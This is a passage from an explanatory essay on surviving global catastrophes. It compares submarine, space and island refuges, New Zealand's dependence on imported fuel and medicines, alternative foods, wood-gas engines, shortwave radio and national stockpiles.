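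The need for maintenance would probably be the first limit on how long a submarine could serve as a refuge. Submarines rust, and sea life grows on their hulls. Turchin and Green think one could last at most five years without an overhaul in port. They suggest keeping the submarine almost stationary to reduce wear, and letting it surface once the air is safe. They also propose assigning each submarine an uninhabited island with a dock and fertile soil, where the crew could start farming.

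Converting an old submarine into a refuge would cost an estimated $100 million to $1 billion. A new one designed as a refuge would cost an estimated $2 billion, which looks too low, because the same source puts the price of America's newest missile submarines at $6 billion. Under a more modest plan, costing $1–100 million, navies would keep their submarines on military duty but recruit more women and add seeds, books and survival equipment.

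Turchin and Green accept that more people would survive most disasters on land than in submarines. They guess that a submarine refuge would have a 1–10% chance of ensuring human survival, depending on the event. They take engineered diseases more seriously than Beckstead does. A submarine already at sea when an outbreak began would be well isolated, though one in port might already have an infected crew.

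### Settlements off Earth

A settlement on Mars or the Moon would be out of reach of almost anything that happened on Earth, including an asteroid impact or a pandemic. Elon Musk has proposed moving a million people to Mars for this reason. But nobody has spent more than about three days on the surface of another world.

Turchin and Green estimate that the cost of a refuge in space would start above $1 trillion. The International Space Station cost more than $100 billion and housed six people when they wrote. Baum and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by adding refuges to space missions that governments or companies would fly anyway.

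The weakest point of a space settlement is spare parts, as on the space station. To survive alone, a settlement would have to make its own parts, medicines and computer chips. Until it could, a collapse on Earth would kill the settlers too, though more slowly. Space settlements may be worth building in later centuries, but they offer no protection against a catastrophe in the next few decades.

| Refuge | Most useful against | Endurance | Cost | Weakest dependency |
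| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bunker | Fallout, or disease if people enter in time | Usually a year or less | About $35,000 a place in one private scheme | Stored food |
| Submarine on normal duty | Nuclear attack, disease | Months | $1–100 million for extra equipment and training | Food |
| Converted submarine | The same | Perhaps three to five years | $100 million to $1 billion | Dockyards |
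| Moon or Mars settlement | Disasters confined to Earth | As long as its spare parts last | Over $1 trillion | Parts from Earth |

### Which islands would do best

Large islands can protect millions of people instead of a few hundred. They can close their borders in a pandemic, and the surrounding sea slows the cooling in a nuclear winter.

*The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (Boyd and Wilson, 2020) compared island nations as places where technological society might survive a very deadly disease. (Matt Boyd is a New Zealand researcher, not the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who wrote about the Inuit.) A later study, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 measures into a score between 0 and 1. Australia scored highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

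COVID-19 gave some support to the general idea. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people on islands in 2020–2021, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than normal. Luck and good government may explain part of the difference. With a deadlier disease, countries would also need to close their borders quickly, and Boyd and Wilson did not measure how quickly each country could do so.

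The same two researchers first asked which islands could still feed themselves in a nuclear winter. They reduced each country's food production per person by the losses projected in a climate and crop model. With 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, only five of 38 island nations stayed above 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. The table shows figures from their preprint, some of which changed slightly on publication.

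| Island nation | Kilocalories per person per day now | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Average rank on resilience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 2.8 |
| Vanuatu | 3,280 | 3,146 | Below the top six |
| Solomon Islands | 3,385 | 2,939 | Below the top six |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 4.4 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 5.8 |

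Australia could feed another 85 million people in this scenario. For the last column, Boyd and Wilson averaged each country's rank on 13 criteria: food, energy, communication, infrastructure, access to trade, manufacturing, social cohesion, social capital, political stability, defence, education, health security and population.

Averaging ranks is crude because a high rank for education can offset a low one for fuel, though a well-educated population cannot make up for a lack of diesel. Some of the measures also describe normal life better than life after a catastrophe. The researchers measured communication by the share of people who use the internet, which may mean little once undersea cables or distant data centres fail. The food test is more convincing because it sets a minimum that a country must meet, but it assumes that farmers still have fuel and that everyone gets a share.

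Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on nuclear winter, lost infrastructure and pandemics, and found no place safe from everything. Australia appeared most often as a resilient country, but it is allied with the United States and could be a nuclear target. New Zealand has volcanoes and is exposed to solar storms. Iceland would cool sharply in a nuclear winter. The review counted how often documents named each country or described features that fitted it. These counts partly reflect how much attention researchers have paid to each place. Many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand come from a small group that includes Matt Boyd, who co-wrote the review.

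### New Zealand without imports

New Zealand normally exports nearly four times as much food energy as its people eat. Boyd and Wilson estimate that in the worst nuclear winter, the food it produces for export would still provide 165% of the energy New Zealanders now eat, with milk powder alone providing about 90%. Starvation would therefore result from a failure in the supply of farming inputs, in processing or in transport.

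Fuel would probably be the first problem. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022. In 2025, more than 90% of its fuel came from South Korea, Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, according to the business ministry (MBIE) page *Fuel security*. Those countries import their crude, much of it through the Strait of Hormuz in normal times.

New Zealanders use about 10 million litres of diesel a day. The law requires importers to hold at least 21 days' worth, and large importers will need 28 days' worth from July 2028, according to MBIE's *Minimum stockholding obligation*. Ships in nearby waters count towards this. Newstalk ZB's *All eyes on diesel as Govt set to release latest fuel stocks* gives the position on 22 March 2026, early in the Gulf war:

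| Where the diesel was | Days of normal use |
| --- | --- |
| Stored in the country | 18.1 |
| On ships in New Zealand ports | 11.6 |
| On ships still on their way | 16.7 |

If the ships still on their way had turned back, the country would have had just under 30 days of diesel. But supplies kept arriving, and by late May the main effect was higher prices.

The government has since arranged an extra diesel reserve of about 90 million litres, or nine days' use, and spent NZ$21.6 million refurbishing the tanks. According to the New Zealand Government's *Diesel reserve extended to maintain fuel security* (2026), the agreement runs until August 2027.

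Growing basic food takes surprisingly little fuel, so even a nine-day diesel reserve would be useful. Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, calculated that farmers could grow enough wheat to feed the whole population with as little as 5.4 million litres of diesel a year, if the climate stayed normal. That is about half a day's national use. Dairy farming would need around seven times as much. The reserve could in principle cover 16 wheat harvests, although the diesel would go bad before it was all used. Farmers could also grow canola for biodiesel, but the country would need more processing plants.

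The calculation covers farming but not the lorries that take wheat to mills and bread to cities. It also assumes that dairy farmers would have the seed and machinery to switch to wheat before the milk supply fails. Still, a government that reserved diesel for food from the first day would have far more time than one that did not restrict sales.

Medicines would be harder to replace. New Zealand cannot make any of its ten most commonly prescribed medicines, including paracetamol and the antibiotic amoxicillin, according to Indian Weekender's *NZ at Risk of Medicine Shortage in Global Crisis*. Australia might help, because it has a petrochemical industry and grows poppies for morphine, as RNZ (2025) reports. But Australia imports many of its own medicines and most of its fuel.

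Machines would fail more gradually. New Zealand imports tyres, valves, lubricating oil and electronics, and companies often fly in foreign experts to repair essential equipment. Hydropower stations need no imported fuel, but they need parts, as do the milking sheds and water pumps they power.

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that it was hard to see why New Zealand wouldn't come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions intact. Boyd and Wilson think it could instead return towards eighteenth-century farming. Ord is probably right that most people there could survive. Keeping their technology would depend on how many essential machines they could repair without imports, and nobody has made a full list of those machines.

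### Foods that need little sunlight

David Denkenberger, an engineer who co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has spent more than a decade studying what people could eat if ordinary crops failed. In *Feeding Everyone No Matter What* (2014), he and Joshua Pearce argued that making new kinds of food would be cheaper than storing enough for everyone in advance.

Feeding eight billion people 600 grams of dry grain a day for five years would take almost nine billion tonnes, or roughly three years of the world's cereal harvest.

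People already make most of the proposed foods on a small scale. The estimates of how fast production could grow are only calculations.

| Food | What people have already done | What researchers have calculated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seaweed | Farmed tens of millions of tonnes a year | The equivalent of 45% of human food demand within 9–14 months |
| Protein from microbes fed on hydrogen | Made small amounts for sale | 3–10% of the world's protein needs after one year |
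| Sugar from wood and straw | Made it in factories, including in wartime | Existing paper mills could be converted |
| Protein from tree leaves | Tested extracts in laboratories | Could add to diets if the leaves prove safe |

The seaweed estimate comes from *Seaweed as a resilient food solution after a nuclear war* (2024), by Florian Jehn and several ALLFED colleagues. In their model, seaweed is farmed in tropical seas, and the main limit is how fast people can build the farms. Much of the crop would have to be fed to animals or made into fuel, because seaweed contains too much iodine for people to live on it. The microbial estimate comes from Juan García Martínez and colleagues (2021), who assume that construction crews work around the clock.

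Alternative foods such as leaves still need much more testing. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* screened an extract of red maple leaves and found at least eight toxic chemicals. The researchers thought these posed little danger unless someone ate a lot of the extract, but hungry people might do that. The results for one species are also little guide to the safety of others.

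*Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* found that combinations of such foods could provide adequate diets even in a severe nuclear winter, though some vitamins or minerals might run short. This result is also a calculation, and it assumes production expands quickly.

In a severe nuclear winter, grain reserves might run out within four to eight months, before the seaweed farms reached their target. People could fill some of the gap by rationing, slaughtering livestock and eating animal feed. But during each month of delay in starting the farms, people would eat food that they couldn't replace.

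Microbial food depends on factories, electricity and specialised parts, so it suits a country that has lost sunlight but kept its industry. After a nuclear war that destroyed both, people would need simpler measures, such as planting hardy crops, gathering seaweed and growing mushrooms on logs. Most of the favourable estimates also come from ALLFED researchers. A national trial of converting a real paper mill or building a large seaweed farm at emergency speed would be more convincing than another model.

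### Engines, hand tools and radios

Wood-gas engines have a much better record. Burning wood with too little air produces a gas containing carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which can run an ordinary petrol engine once it is cooled and filtered. Around a million vehicles used wood gas or similar fuels during the Second World War, when petrol was scarce. Sweden converted roughly 70,000 vehicles in about two years, though its factories were undamaged.

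In 1989 the US emergency agency FEMA published instructions for a simple wood-gas generator that its designers had tried on a farm tractor. About 2.5 kg of dry wood replaces a litre of petrol, so an engine that normally burns 10 litres an hour needs about 200 kg of wood for an eight-hour day. The engine loses perhaps a third or more of its power, and a gas leak can poison the driver with carbon monoxide.

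Diesel engines running on wood gas usually need some diesel to ignite it. If they used a fifth of the normal amount, a month's supply of diesel would last five months. Mechanics would have to build the wood-gas generators during that time, from sheet metal and pipes that most towns could salvage.

Hand tools need no fuel, but they need many more workers. A skilled person with a scythe can cut about 0.4 hectares of grain a day, while a combine harvester may cut 30. Replacing the combine would take about 75 skilled people with scythes, and others to bind and thresh the crop. Few farms have even one scythe, though a blacksmith could make more from scrap steel. Beginners would also cut much more slowly than people who grew up using scythes.

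Cuba partly returned to simpler farming in the early 1990s, when it lost cheap Soviet fuel and fertiliser. Farmers went back to working with oxen, and people in cities grew vegetables. The country avoided mass starvation, but average food intake fell by about a third and many adults lost weight. Cuba also still had a government and some foreign trade, which a country might not have after a global collapse.

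Communication might be easier to restore. Shortwave radio signals bounce off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so a 100-watt transmitter powered by a car battery and a solar panel can reach another continent without cables or satellites. Amateur radio operators helped pass messages out of Puerto Rico in 2017, after Hurricane Maria knocked out most of the island's telephone network.

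Nobody has tested a civilian radio network large enough to coordinate food deliveries or restart power grids across many countries. Jehn and colleagues think that some armed forces probably have suitable backups but that civilians are less well prepared. Spare radios would need protection from electromagnetic pulses, and solar storms can block shortwave signals for hours or days. The operators may be the weakest point, since they would have to agree on frequencies beforehand and practise using them.

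### Public stockpiles

Some governments store essential goods so that people have time to organise substitutes. Finland and Switzerland have kept large reserves since the Cold War.

| Goods | Finland | Switzerland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Food | About nine months of grain | Three to four months of staples such as grain, rice and sugar |
| Fuel | About five months of imported fuels | 4.5 months of petrol, diesel and heating oil |
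| Medicines | Three to ten months, depending on the medicine | About three months for several important types |

These are mostly targets or legal minimums, measured against normal use. Switzerland requires private companies to hold much of its stock, and they sell and replace old goods in their ordinary business. The system costs each resident roughly 10–15 francs a year, which is very cheap for several months of supplies.

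The European Commission's *EU Stockpiling Strategy* (July 2025) mainly proposes a network through which governments can share information, find gaps and coordinate stocks of food, medicines, fuel, generators and other essentials. It does not specify how long these stocks must last, but an older EU law sets a minimum for oil, usually 90 days of net imports. In March 2025 the Commission encouraged households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. Three days would cover most power cuts, but some homes in Texas had no electricity for four days in 2021.

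By the endurance formula, Finland's nine months of grain would last 22.5 months if the harvest fell to 60% of what people eat, but only 10 months if it fell to 10%. Finland produces no crude oil, however, so it would have to cut its fuel use drastically.

Weapons, floods or fires could also destroy a central warehouse. Spreading stocks among many towns reduces that risk and the amount of food that needs transport, but makes the stocks harder to guard and replace.

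### Self-sufficiency and trade

A country that grows its own food is safer if trade stops, but it still benefits from trade if its harvest fails. After the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 cooled the climate and ruined crops in western Europe, grain imported from Russia helped to limit the famine.

Suppose a country needs 100 units of food a year. The table shows how much food its people would have under different policies, assuming imports can cover any shortfall while trade is working.

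| Policy | Harvest halves but trade works | Trade stops but harvest is normal | Both happen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grow 50 and import 50 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Grow 100 and keep no trading links | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Grow 100 and keep trading links | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Do the same and store 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 for one year |

A country can therefore grow enough food without cutting itself off from trade, but it may have to farm poor land, pay more for food in normal years, or keep ports and contracts that it rarely uses. Many countries do not have enough farmland to feed themselves. For Singapore or Kuwait, food stocks and reliable trading partners are more realistic.

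Being self-sufficient in food also offers little protection if the tractors need imported diesel, as they do in New Zealand. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands have little industry to lose, so their people might keep more of their present way of life after trade ended, although they already have fewer hospitals and machines.

Jehn and colleagues find the same conflict in other systems. Linked power grids let countries help one another, but can spread a blackout. High-yield farms build up a larger surplus than farms that use little fertiliser, but lose more when the fertiliser runs out. They favour measures that help in most catastrophes, such as capable government, dispersed stocks and agreements to keep trading.

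A stock needs to last as long as it takes to replace. Four months of grain would give Swiss officials time to find another seller but not to grow winter wheat, which takes about ten months from sowing to harvest. Building a biodiesel refinery would take more than 30 days, so New Zealand's government would have to ration its month of diesel at once to make it last.
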